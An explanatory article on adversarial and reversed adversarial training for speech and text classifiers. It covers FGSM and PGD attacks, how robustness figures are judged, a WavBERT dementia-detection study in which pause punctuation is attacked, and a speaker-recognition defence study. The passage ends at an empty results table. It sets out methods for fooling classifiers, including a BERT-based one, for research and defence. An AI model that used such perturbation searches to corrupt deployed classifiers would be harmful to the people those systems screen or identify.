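# Adversarial training and reversed adversarial training as defences for speech and text classifiers

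## How classifiers are attacked and how adversarial training responds

Adversarial training is a method of making a classifier harder to fool. Developers alter training inputs slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong, then train it on the altered inputs with the correct labels. In reversed adversarial training, developers alter the inputs in the opposite direction, which makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, then train it on these easier inputs, also with the correct labels.

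Most research on both methods concerns images. Speech and text classifiers are vulnerable to the same attacks, and some are used for tasks where a wrong label matters, such as checking a caller's identity, detecting faked voices or looking for signs of dementia in speech.

A classifier takes an input, such as a recording or a sentence, scores each of a fixed set of labels, and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called parameters, to lower a loss. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303.

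An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within set limits, to raise this loss, usually until the classifier gives a wrong label. The perturbation set contains all the changes the attacker may make, and its size is the budget, written ε when it is a number.

### What the attacker may change

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, the samples of a waveform, and an attacker can add a small amount to each of them. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, attack speech in this way. Their systems transcribe speech and do not classify it, but a speech classifier takes the same waveform and is open to the same kind of noise. They set the budget relative to the loudness of each recording, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

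$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert \delta\rVert_2}$$

x is the recording, δ is the added noise, and the bars stand for overall size. At 40 decibels the noise is 1/100 the size of the recording, and at 30 decibels about 1/32. Attacks in that range had already made an undefended recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose.

Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so the attacker has to replace, add or delete a whole character or word. For example, the review "The plot is slow and the ending is dull" is labelled negative, and swapping "dull" for "tedious" leaves it negative. If the classifier now returns positive, the new sentence is an adversarial example. The perturbation set here might allow one swap per sentence, chosen from a list of approved synonyms.

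Both examples assume a label-preserving change, one that leaves the correct label the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for keeping changes small, since a small change should not alter the true class and so should not alter the classifier's answer. Larger changes can also preserve the label. Someone who disguises a malicious program may rewrite as much of it as they like, provided that it still does its damage. Small changes are less reliably label-preserving in text than in sound, because one short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a change does alter the correct label, adversarial training puts a wrong label into the training data.

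### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in what they know about the classifier. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the following terms:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and its parameters.
- A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only send inputs and read what comes back. In a score-based attack the answer includes the classifier's confidence scores, while in a decision-based attack it is the label alone.
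- A gray-box attacker falls in between and may know, for instance, the architecture but not the parameters.

White-box access makes an attack much easier because the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient shows which direction to change each audio sample or pixel to raise the loss fastest. Black-box attackers have to estimate this from repeated queries, and according to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute classifier, attack it with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the real target, which often works.

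Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A classifier that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

### Training against the worst allowed change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is one of two papers that established adversarial training in its present form. Szegedy and others had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, but generating each adversarial input required a slow optimisation. The 2014 paper reduced the computation by replacing this optimisation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single calculation that moves every coordinate of the input by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient.

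Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight in training. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.25. A network trained without adversarial examples misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% for a network of the same size.

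Training with random noise of the same size, as a control, gave almost no protection. The networks still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the training examples need changes that all push the network's output the same way, as an attacker's do.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the aim as a min-max problem:

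$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula is the largest loss L that any change δ in the perturbation set S can cause for an input x with correct label y. The symbol 𝔼 averages these worst losses over the data, and the outer part minimises that average over the parameters θ. If the resulting value is close to zero, no change in S can fool the classifier on typical inputs, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside S.

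One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Hold the parameters still and search, for each input, for the allowed change that raises the loss most.
3. Put the altered inputs in place of the originals, or beside them, and keep the labels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on this batch with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a little way against it.

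The next step starts a fresh search, because the parameters have moved and the old changes may no longer be the worst ones.

Step 4 needs justification because the parameters affect the loss directly and also affect which change is the worst, and the update ignores this second effect. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the worst change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

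Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. With a search of seven gradient steps, each update needs roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. The network also needs more capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong search, some gave every image the same label, even though they learned the task well when trained on clean images.

### Searching in sound and searching in text

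Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search for continuous inputs such as images and waveforms. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss changes with each coordinate at the current point. The rule uses only the gradient's sign, moving every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any coordinate that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss. FGSM is in effect a single large step of the same kind.

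The extra steps justify the added computation because the loss is nonlinear. A direction that raises the loss at the starting point may stop raising it a little further on, and PGD updates its direction at each step. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They take this as evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone, though they do not rule out rare points with much higher loss. They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to resist FGSM but not PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues measured robustness only to FGSM, so their results are not reliable evidence of robustness to other attacks.

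For text, a common substitute is greedy search over edits. *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection using Adversarial Learning* (Zhu, Tran and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple version. The classifier takes transcripts in which punctuation marks represent pauses, and the attacker can add, delete or replace one mark at a time. The search generates every version of the transcript that is one edit away, runs the classifier on each, and keeps the version with the lowest score for the correct label. It then repeats the process from that version, stopping after 20 rounds or earlier if no single edit lowers the score further.

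This search uses only the classifier's scores, so a score-based black-box attacker could run it with a manageable number of queries. With three kinds of mark, a 100-word transcript has 99 gaps between words and 297 possible single edits, so 20 rounds take at most 5,940 queries. Trying every combination of marks would take about 4 × 10⁵⁹ queries.

A greedy search saves work by trying fewer combinations of edits, but it can miss a pair that fools the classifier together when neither edit lowers the score alone. A failed greedy attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed exhaustive search. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that if the search used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples, the model will not resist a stronger search later.

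Both searches can also be run in reverse. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) change the plus sign in the PGD rule to a minus, so that each step lowers the loss. They call the result an inverse adversarial example. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed reversed adversarial training under that name, keep the edit that gives the correct label the highest score instead of the lowest.

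### A worked example with two features

For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the worst change to an input without a search. Suppose the classifier has weights w = (1, 0.5) and gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature. A positive score means label +1 and a negative score means label −1. The input is (1, 1), the correct label is +1, and the attacker may move each feature by up to 0.4.

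The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label. It is positive when the answer is right, and a larger margin means the score is further on the correct side of zero. Here the margin is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.201.

The attacker wants to lower the score. Both weights are positive, so the most damaging move is to lower both features by the full 0.4, which gives (0.6, 0.6). The margin drops to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.341. The label is still correct, and the attacker would need a budget of more than 1.0 per feature to make it wrong.

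The same reasoning works for any linear classifier. Moving feature i by at most ε changes the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. The attacker picks the harmful direction for each feature separately, and the damage adds up:

$$\text{worst-case margin} = y\,(w\cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example this is 1.5 − 0.4 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.9. A constant term in the score would not change the amount subtracted.

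The sum of absolute weights measures how sensitive the score is to its inputs, and adversarial training penalises this sensitivity by subtracting ε times the sum from the margin. A reversed search adds the same amount to the margin, so training on its results rewards the sensitivity instead. The effect on a single update depends on the size of each feature. With both features at 1, well above the budget, an update on the altered input still raises both weights, but by 0.173 times the learning rate instead of 0.182. If the second feature were 0.2, ordinary training would raise its weight, because the feature points weakly towards the right answer. But the attacker can turn 0.2 into −0.2, so adversarial training would lower the weight. The classifier therefore learns to depend less on features that the attacker can reverse within the budget.

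Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for logistic regression and compared it with L1 weight decay, which adds the sum of absolute weights directly to the loss. Adversarial training puts the sum inside the loss, next to the margin, so the penalty fades once the margin is large and the loss is almost flat, whereas the weight-decay penalty never fades. On MNIST, they successfully trained a network with an adversarial budget of 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with more than 5% errors on its own training data. They also warn that when a classifier cannot fit the data well, the margins stay small, the penalty remains, and adversarial training makes the fit worse.

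The formula also shows why tiny changes can do so much harm. Their combined effect on the score grows with the number of features, even when the limit on each feature stays the same. One second of speech at 16,000 samples per second has 16,000 features. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, changing each sample by 0.01 can move the score by 1.6, which is more than the whole margin in the example. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough over short distances for small changes to add up in the same way.

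### What a robustness figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack. The second definition includes the attack for a good reason. One network from Mądry and colleagues, trained with PGD on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, produced all of these results:

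| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Every attack has the same budget of 8 steps on a pixel scale of about 256. A developer who ran only the first transferred attack could report that the network loses almost no accuracy. With ordinary training, the same design reaches 95.2% accuracy on unattacked inputs, about eight points more than with adversarial training. NIST describes this kind of loss as usual for adversarial training.

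An attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget or because the search missed one. A classifier's accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack. A more thorough search can lower this limit but not raise it.

The attacker's budget needs stating for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues cite a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label those images correctly 70% of the time. The 70% figure reflected the weakness of the attack used, FGSM. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated attacker and budget, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

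Even a test that states its attack is weak evidence for a defence if the attack doesn't take that defence into account. An adaptive attack is designed, or at least rerun, with knowledge of the defence being tested. For adversarial training, this means at least repeating the search for adversarial examples on the retrained classifier, since examples found against the old classifier may fail simply because the parameters have changed. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses their rules to judge defences.

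Past results support this strictness. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced some form of adaptive attack, and substantially lowered the reported accuracy of every one without new techniques. The original attacks had often broken an earlier defence but had not been adjusted to the new one.

Masked gradients are a frequent cause of such false results. A classifier's gradients are masked when they give an attack no useful direction to follow, even though changes within the attack's budget could produce wrong answers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference depended on this effect, and they broke six of them completely and one partly. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness,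 so that a single gradient was misleading, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Olivier and Raj faced the first two problems in their speech defence, which adds random noise and then cleans up the sound. To attack it fairly, they averaged the gradient over 16 runs and computed it as if the cleaning step left the sound unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

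- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none;
- a larger budget does not bring more successful attacks.

The digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues weakly shows one of these signs. After adversarial training, it misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples generated from the original network, compared with 17.9% of those generated from its own. Athalye and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues with full access and found no sign of masked gradients. They measured 47% accuracy at the same budget, close to the 45.8% originally reported.

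A greedy text search uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. The search can still fail if no single edit changes the classifier's score, or if the classifier's confidence scores are miscalibrated. When it finds no adversarial example, there may be none within the edit budget, or there may be one that requires two edits together and that the search missed.

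## Detecting dementia from pauses: both kinds of training on one classifier

The search over punctuation marks described above comes from an experiment that Zhu and colleagues presented at a signal-processing conference in 2022. They applied both kinds of training to the same dementia classifier. They used altered transcripts to measure which pauses in a person's speech push the classifier towards its answer, and were not trying to build a defence.

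The classifier predicts whether a speaker has Alzheimer's disease from a recording of them describing the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene from a standard language test. The recordings come from ADReSSo, a public challenge that Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021) describe in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*. Entrants received the audio without transcripts. The organisers matched patients and healthy speakers for age and gender, removed steady background noise and evened out the volume to make it harder for a classifier to rely on these differences.

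### How WavBERT turns pauses into punctuation

Zhu, Obyat and colleagues (2021), in *WavBERT*, built the classifier from two existing models. Wav2vec is a speech recogniser that converts sound into letters. BERT is a language model that learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia, and developers can train it further to classify text. Wav2vec produces no punctuation, so a plain transcript would lose the pauses. WavBERT keeps them as follows:

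1. Wav2vec assigns a letter, an apostrophe, a blank or a word separator to each short slice of the recording.
2. WavBERT merges repeated letters and drops the blanks inside words, so that "t, blank, w, w, o, o" becomes "two".
3. It counts the blanks and separators between each pair of words and uses the count as the length of the pause.
4. It inserts a period where the pause reaches an upper threshold, and a comma where it passes only a lower one.
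5. BERT takes the punctuated transcript as input, and a few added layers turn its output into a score for each label.

The thresholds come from the training data. To set the one for periods, Zhu, Obyat and colleagues tried different lengths t, put a period at every pause at least that long, and measured BERT's loss ℓ in predicting the words of each transcript. They chose the length at which the two groups differed most:

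$$\tau = \arg\max_{t}\;\Big|\,\operatorname*{median}_{\text{patients}}\,\ell(t)\;-\;\operatorname*{median}_{\text{healthy}}\,\ell(t)\,\Big|$$

For commas, they chose the threshold that best separated the average numbers of shorter and longer pauses in the two groups. Both calculations use the diagnoses, so a period in these transcripts marks a pause whose length helped to tell patients from healthy speakers in the training recordings. It need not fall at the end of a sentence.

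The challenge results give a first indication of what the pauses contribute. The last column is calculated from the percentages and the test set size of 71 people.

| Classifier | Accuracy | People labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 78.87% | 56 |
| WavBERT, words only | 73.24% | 52 |
| WavBERT with periods | 83.10% | 59 |
| WavBERT with periods and commas | 80.28% | 57 |

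With periods, the classifier classified seven more people correctly. Zhu, Obyat and colleagues attribute the lower result with commas to overfitting, meaning that the classifier learned chance patterns in a small training set, but the difference is only two people.

For the pause experiment, Zhu and colleagues added a semicolon to mark pauses longer than those marked by a comma but shorter than those marked by a period. They compared three levels of detail: periods alone (level 1), commas and periods (level 2), and all three marks (level 3). They trained the classifier ten times at each level. The average accuracy was 82–83%, and commas no longer appeared to reduce it.

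### What happened when the attack changed the pauses

The attack is the greedy search described earlier, with up to 20 single edits to the punctuation and none to the words. For example, if a healthy speaker says "the water is running over", the attack might add a period to give "the water is. running over", where the period stands for a long hesitation before "running".

The search lowers WavBERT's raw output for the correct label, which is one of two outputs that the classifier then converts into probabilities. The loss depends on both outputs, so the search may occasionally miss the edit that raises the loss most. The edits also apply only to the transcript. In a real recording, a longer silence might change the words that Wav2vec recognises as well.

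One edit reduced the average accuracy from 82–83% to 70–72%, equivalent to about eight people out of 71, and more edits lowered it much further. Zhu and colleagues point out that people often pause for reasons unrelated to their memory or thinking, so a classifier this sensitive to a single edit could make mistakes even without an attacker.

Zhu and colleagues also counted the edits that the search chose. The counts for the first step at level 1 are:

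| Edit chosen | On patients' transcripts, to make them look healthy | On healthy speakers' transcripts, to make them look like patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Add a period | 90 | 357 |
| Delete a period | 242 | 3 |

The most damaging single edit was almost always adding a long pause for healthy speakers and usually removing one for patients, though in 90 cases adding a period made a patient's transcript look healthier. This is plausible if the period falls where a sentence would normally end.

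Shorter pauses had a different effect. At level 2, the first step added a comma to a patient's transcript 34 times and to a healthy speaker's only once. Commas therefore tended to count as a sign of health, so the classifier uses more than the number of pauses.

Each person is counted ten times, once for each trained copy of the classifier, so the right-hand column adds up to 360 for the 36 healthy speakers. The left-hand column adds up to 332 instead of the expected 350, presumably because no single edit lowered the score in 18 cases.

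#### Which level depends most on pauses

After 20 steps, accuracy was lowest at level 3. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this classifier relies more on pauses and is therefore more vulnerable. However, the attacker also has more options at level 3, because it can add any of three marks or replace one with another.

The edit counts suggest that this mattered. On patients' transcripts, the search made about 7 edits on average at level 1 before it stopped, compared with 17 at level 3. With periods alone, it often ran out of useful changes. The level 3 classifier may well rely more on pauses, but it also faced a larger perturbation set, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

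A similar problem affects the conclusion that the position of a pause matters more than its length. Zhu and colleagues base this on the small number of replacements compared with additions and deletions. But deleting a period removes the recorded pause entirely, which changes its length more than replacing the period with a comma does. A greedy search would therefore tend to select deletions even if only length mattered.

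#### Pauses after "is"

To find the sensitive pauses, Zhu and colleagues listed the words on either side of each edit. They highlighted pauses between "is" and another verb. At level 2, the first step changed the pause in "is drying" 13 times and the pause in "is running" 11 times. In the training recordings, they found long pauses in this position only in patients' speech.

The check clearly explains the classifier's behaviour, since only speakers with dementia paused for long after "is" in the training data. It is less certain that this pause is a reliable sign in other people, because the training set has only 166 people and a rare pattern can easily appear in just one group. The 13 edits could also come from as few as two test speakers, since there were ten copies of the classifier. Other positions in the same list were at least as common, including "of the" with 17 edits and "it looks"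 with 15.

Some of the sensitive pauses had little to do with the patient's own hesitation:

- Wav2vec sometimes misspelled what it heard, and the search often chose pauses beside the resulting non-words, such as "tote ofor". Zhu and colleagues suggest that BERT has little knowledge of such strings.
- The recordings include the interviewer. After five steps, the search had repeatedly changed pauses in phrases such as "the picture, tell me", which belong to the instructions.

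Transcription errors may even help a classifier detect dementia. Luz and colleagues found that their classifiers performed well on transcripts full of errors. They speculate that the errors themselves were a sign of dementia, because speech affected by dementia is harder to recognise.

### How the two kinds of training worked

Zhu and colleagues then ran the search on the training transcripts and trained WavBERT on the originals and the altered versions together.

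Adversarial training used the lowest-confidence versions. Judging by the test counts, healthy speakers' transcripts mostly gained long pauses and patients' transcripts mostly lost them, at least in the early steps. Reversed adversarial training, the paper's own proposal, used the highest-confidence versions. These would tend to have more long pauses for patients and fewer for healthy speakers.

Zhu and colleagues appear to have generated the altered transcripts once, before training on them, whereas Mądry and colleagues search for new perturbations at every update. The edits to the transcripts may therefore have become outdated as the model's parameters changed.

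Zhu and colleagues expected adversarial training to make the classifier less effective, because the altered transcripts would harm training. They expected reversed adversarial training to make it more effective. By "effective" they mean accurate on the test recordings, not robust to attack.

Accuracy fell slightly after both adversarial training and reversed adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues describe the falls as not significant, but their text gives no figure for either and names no statistical test. They had expected adversarial training to lower accuracy and reversed adversarial training to raise it.

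The easier transcripts did not help, possibly because they contain the same words from the same 166 people and so add no information about how other patients speak. The classifier may also have had little left to learn from them. In the original WavBERT recipe, training stopped when the loss fell below one millionth or after 2,000 passes. A loss that low means a probability of about 0.999999 for the correct label, so an even easier version produces almost no gradient. The pause experiment used a higher learning rate and at most 100 passes, so its loss may not have fallen quite as low.

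### How much a test on 71 people can detect

The preprint by Luz and colleagues gives a total of 242 recordings, but the published version corrects this to 237. *Gated Multi-Graph Fusion via Graph Attention Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) lists 166 people for training and 71 for testing. Of those 71, 35 have Alzheimer's disease and 36 are healthy. The edit counts above fit these numbers.

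With 71 people, one person is worth 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy of 82.5% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.825 \times 0.175}{71}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 91%. Averaging over ten trained copies does not remove this uncertainty, because all ten face the same 71 people. It can reduce it somewhat if the copies disagree about individuals, so 4.5 points is an upper figure.

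Gauder and colleagues (2021), who entered the same challenge with a different method, estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from their development results. The intervals for their five systems all overlapped even with 166 people per sample, and they were wider with 71.

Comparing the original classifier with the retrained one is more precise than this, since both label the same people and only changed answers count, but it is still a weak test. If retraining turned five right answers into wrong ones and corrected none, McNemar's exact test, a standard paired test, would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. At least six answers would have to change from right to wrong, a fall of 8.5 points, for the difference to be significant. If retraining also corrected some answers, the fall would have to be larger.

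So a real loss or gain of several points could easily go undetected. A small fall after reversed adversarial training does not show that the method is harmful or that it has no effect.

The drop under attack is easier to interpret. The attack searches for changes that cause errors, and the roughly eight lost answers come almost entirely from people whom the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack therefore clearly lowers accuracy, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

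### Does WavBERT have a "limited understanding" of pauses?

Zhu and colleagues take the small change in accuracy as a sign of WavBERT's "limited understanding of pauses". Their reasoning seems to be that if the classifier understood pauses well, training on misleading ones would lower its accuracy and training on helpful ones would raise it, but neither made much difference.

This is hard to square with the attack, where changing the pauses and nothing else cost 11 or 12 points after a single edit. The two findings are compatible if "understanding" means something narrower than use. A classifier can depend heavily on pauses and still use them badly, for instance by treating every long pause after "is" as a sign of dementia. But a small change in accuracy after retraining is not evidence of that either, because quite different outcomes would produce it:

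| What retraining did to the classifier | Accuracy on unaltered recordings | Accuracy after a new pause attack |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer uses pauses | Falls, perhaps towards the 73% of the words-only version | Same as on unaltered recordings |
| It uses pauses as before | About the same | Falls by about as much as before |
| It depends on pauses more | About the same, or higher | Falls further |

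A drop to 73% would probably not look small, so the outcome in the top row is the least likely, unless the classifier learned to make better use of the words. Accuracy on unaltered recordings cannot distinguish between the other two outcomes. A new search on each retrained classifier could, but the study's text describes no such attack. A simpler check would be to delete every mark from the test transcripts and measure how far accuracy falls.

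Without these tests, the experiment does not estimate robust accuracy after either kind of training. It is also unknown whether adversarial training made the classifier rely less on pauses, or whether reversed adversarial training made it rely more on them, as one might expect because its examples exaggerate the difference between the groups.

It is also unclear how much pause marks improve detection in general. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,189 speakers, using a comma for pauses under half a second, a period for pauses up to two seconds and an ellipsis for anything longer. The marks raised BERT's average accuracy from 65.7% to 66.2%, a gain far smaller than the variation between the study's five random splits of the data. Two medical versions of BERT gained 2.4 and 3.6 points.

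These results are not directly comparable with WavBERT's ten-point gain. Li and colleagues used three labels, including mild cognitive impairment, and clips of at most 30 seconds. They also left BERT unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. Still, the gap suggests that WavBERT's gain may come partly from a small test set, or from thresholds chosen to separate the two groups. If pause marks usually add only a point or two, altering them in training is unlikely to change accuracy much, whatever the classifier has learned about them.

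### Whether changing a pause preserves the label

Nobody can check by reading an edited dementia transcript whether it keeps its label, as they could with an edited film review, because the diagnosis comes from a clinical assessment and not from the recording. Zhu and colleagues note that people can hardly judge such speech by eye or ear.

Editing a transcript cannot change whether the speaker has Alzheimer's disease, which is what the label records. But it can change the evidence available to the classifier, whose only input is the transcript, and pauses are part of that evidence. *Efficient Pause Extraction and Encode Strategy for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* reports more pauses in people with the disease than in healthy speakers, in both English and Chinese recordings. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, an editorial on a collection of studies, describes the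 same difference in work by Yuan and others, whose classifier reached 89.6% accuracy with pauses written into the transcripts. Li and colleagues cite research that links longer and more frequent pauses to deposits of tau, a protein involved in the disease, in brain regions affected early.

If pauses are real evidence, even a perfect classifier should change its answer when enough of them change. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that patients make six long pauses on average during a description and healthy speakers make three, that the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events), and that the groups are equally large. A transcript with k long pauses then gives these odds of dementia:

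$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{patient})}{P(k \mid \text{healthy})} = \frac{6^k e^{-6}}{3^k e^{-3}} = 2^k e^{-3}$$

Every extra pause doubles the odds that the speaker is a patient. The odds are 0.80 at four pauses and 1.59 at five, so the most accurate classifier that uses only the number of pauses answers "healthy" for up to four and "patient" for five or more. It is right 76.5% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 60.1% if an attacker may add or delete one pause per person.

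The classifier loses 16 points in this example even though it has no flaw. The averages of six and three are invented, and WavBERT uses words as well as pauses. But the example shows that a drop of 11 or 12 points after one edit is not enough to conclude that a classifier uses pauses wrongly, because the drop may only mean that it uses them.

The number of edits matters too. A healthy person could easily hesitate one extra time, but the recordings last about a minute, so 20 added long pauses would mean one every three seconds. In the example above, they would multiply the odds of dementia by about a million. No classifier that depends on pauses can be expected to withstand changes on this scale, just as none can recognise an image that an attacker has turned completely grey.

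Adversarial training on heavily edited transcripts shows the classifier healthy speakers who hesitate constantly and patients who rarely do. The labels are still correct for the speakers, but such speech may be very unusual in those groups, and a classifier that fits it has to give up useful evidence. The reversed edits seem safer because they agree with the medical findings, but they can still exaggerate the difference between patients and healthy speakers, making it look larger and more regular than it is.

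A tighter perturbation set would make the pause attack a better test. It could, for example, allow only edits that keep the number and position of pauses within the range found in real recordings with the same label. If the classifier still failed, it would be harder to argue that it was responding reasonably to the evidence.

Such a test would also need to rule out unrelated clues in the silences. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) uses versions of the ADReSSo recordings that contain only the silences to investigate classifiers that reach the right answer through an irrelevant cue. WavBERT is less exposed to this problem than a classifier that works directly on sound, because it marks pauses with punctuation, which records their place and length but not their background noise.

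### Altering dementia recordings to protect privacy

Later work aims to protect pauses. In *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*, Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam (2026) add noise to recordings so that an eavesdropper cannot recover the words or identify the speaker, while a clinic can still screen for dementia. They used 552 Cookie Theft recordings from the collection that also supplied ADReSSo.

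Each recording gets a false transcript that replaces nouns and verbs but keeps the hesitations, fillers and pauses. PGD then finds noise that pushes Wav2vec towards the false transcript. The noise is confined to the parts of the recording where the important words are likely to be. Whisper, a different speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 100% on the altered recordings.

The F1 score for dementia detection fell modestly, from 0.83 to 0.79. This score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of cases found. The test set was a fifth of the recordings, or about 110. With that many recordings, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so chance alone could produce a fall of about this size.

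The noise may also have affected the result. The average signal-to-noise ratio was −11.6 decibels for patients and −7.4 for healthy speakers, so the noise had about 3.8 and 2.3 times the amplitude of the speech. A classifier could tell the groups apart by this difference instead of by how people speak. Kenne and colleagues tested their system against attacks on its privacy protection, but not against attempts to change the diagnosis by editing the pauses.

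## Speaker recognition: training and testing against the same kind of noise

*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) tests adversarial training on a classifier that identifies people by their voices. The retrained classifier was attacked again, a test that Zhu and colleagues do not describe for their dementia classifiers. Most of the attacks made small changes to the waveform, within the same limit as the changes used in training, which favoured the defence. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 0% to 43%.

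### The classifier, the attacks and the defences

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of read English by 251 speakers from Librispeech, a public speech collection. They trained the classifier on 90% of each person's recordings and tested it on the rest, so the task is to identify which of the 251 training speakers is talking. Checking a caller's claimed identity is a different task, although developers often train systems for it in the same way.

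A fixed calculation first turns the waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each band of frequencies is over time. A small neural network with 219,000 parameters then identifies the speaker from the spectrogram. The gradient passes back through both parts, so the attacker can change the sound directly. Several earlier attacks changed only the extracted features, so the attacker still had to produce a sound with those features.

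The budget was 0.002 for each audio sample, in training and in the main tests. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. All attacks were white-box:

- FGSM takes one step of the full budget.
- PGD takes 100 steps, each a fifth of the budget.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes a wrong speaker outscore the right one. One version limits the change to each sample, like FGSM and PGD. The other minimises the total size of the change and has no fixed budget.

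Jati and colleagues compared FGSM training, PGD training with ten steps, and Lipschitz regularisation. For both kinds of adversarial training, half of each batch was clean and half was newly attacked. Lipschitz regularisation instead adds a penalty when a small change to the input changes the output too much:

$$\left[\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert_1}{\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2}-K\right]_+$$

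Here f gives the log-probabilities of all speakers, x̃ is a slightly altered recording, and K is the highest ratio allowed. The penalty is zero when the ratio is below K.

The results, averaged over ten runs, are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner, limit per sample | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, no fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
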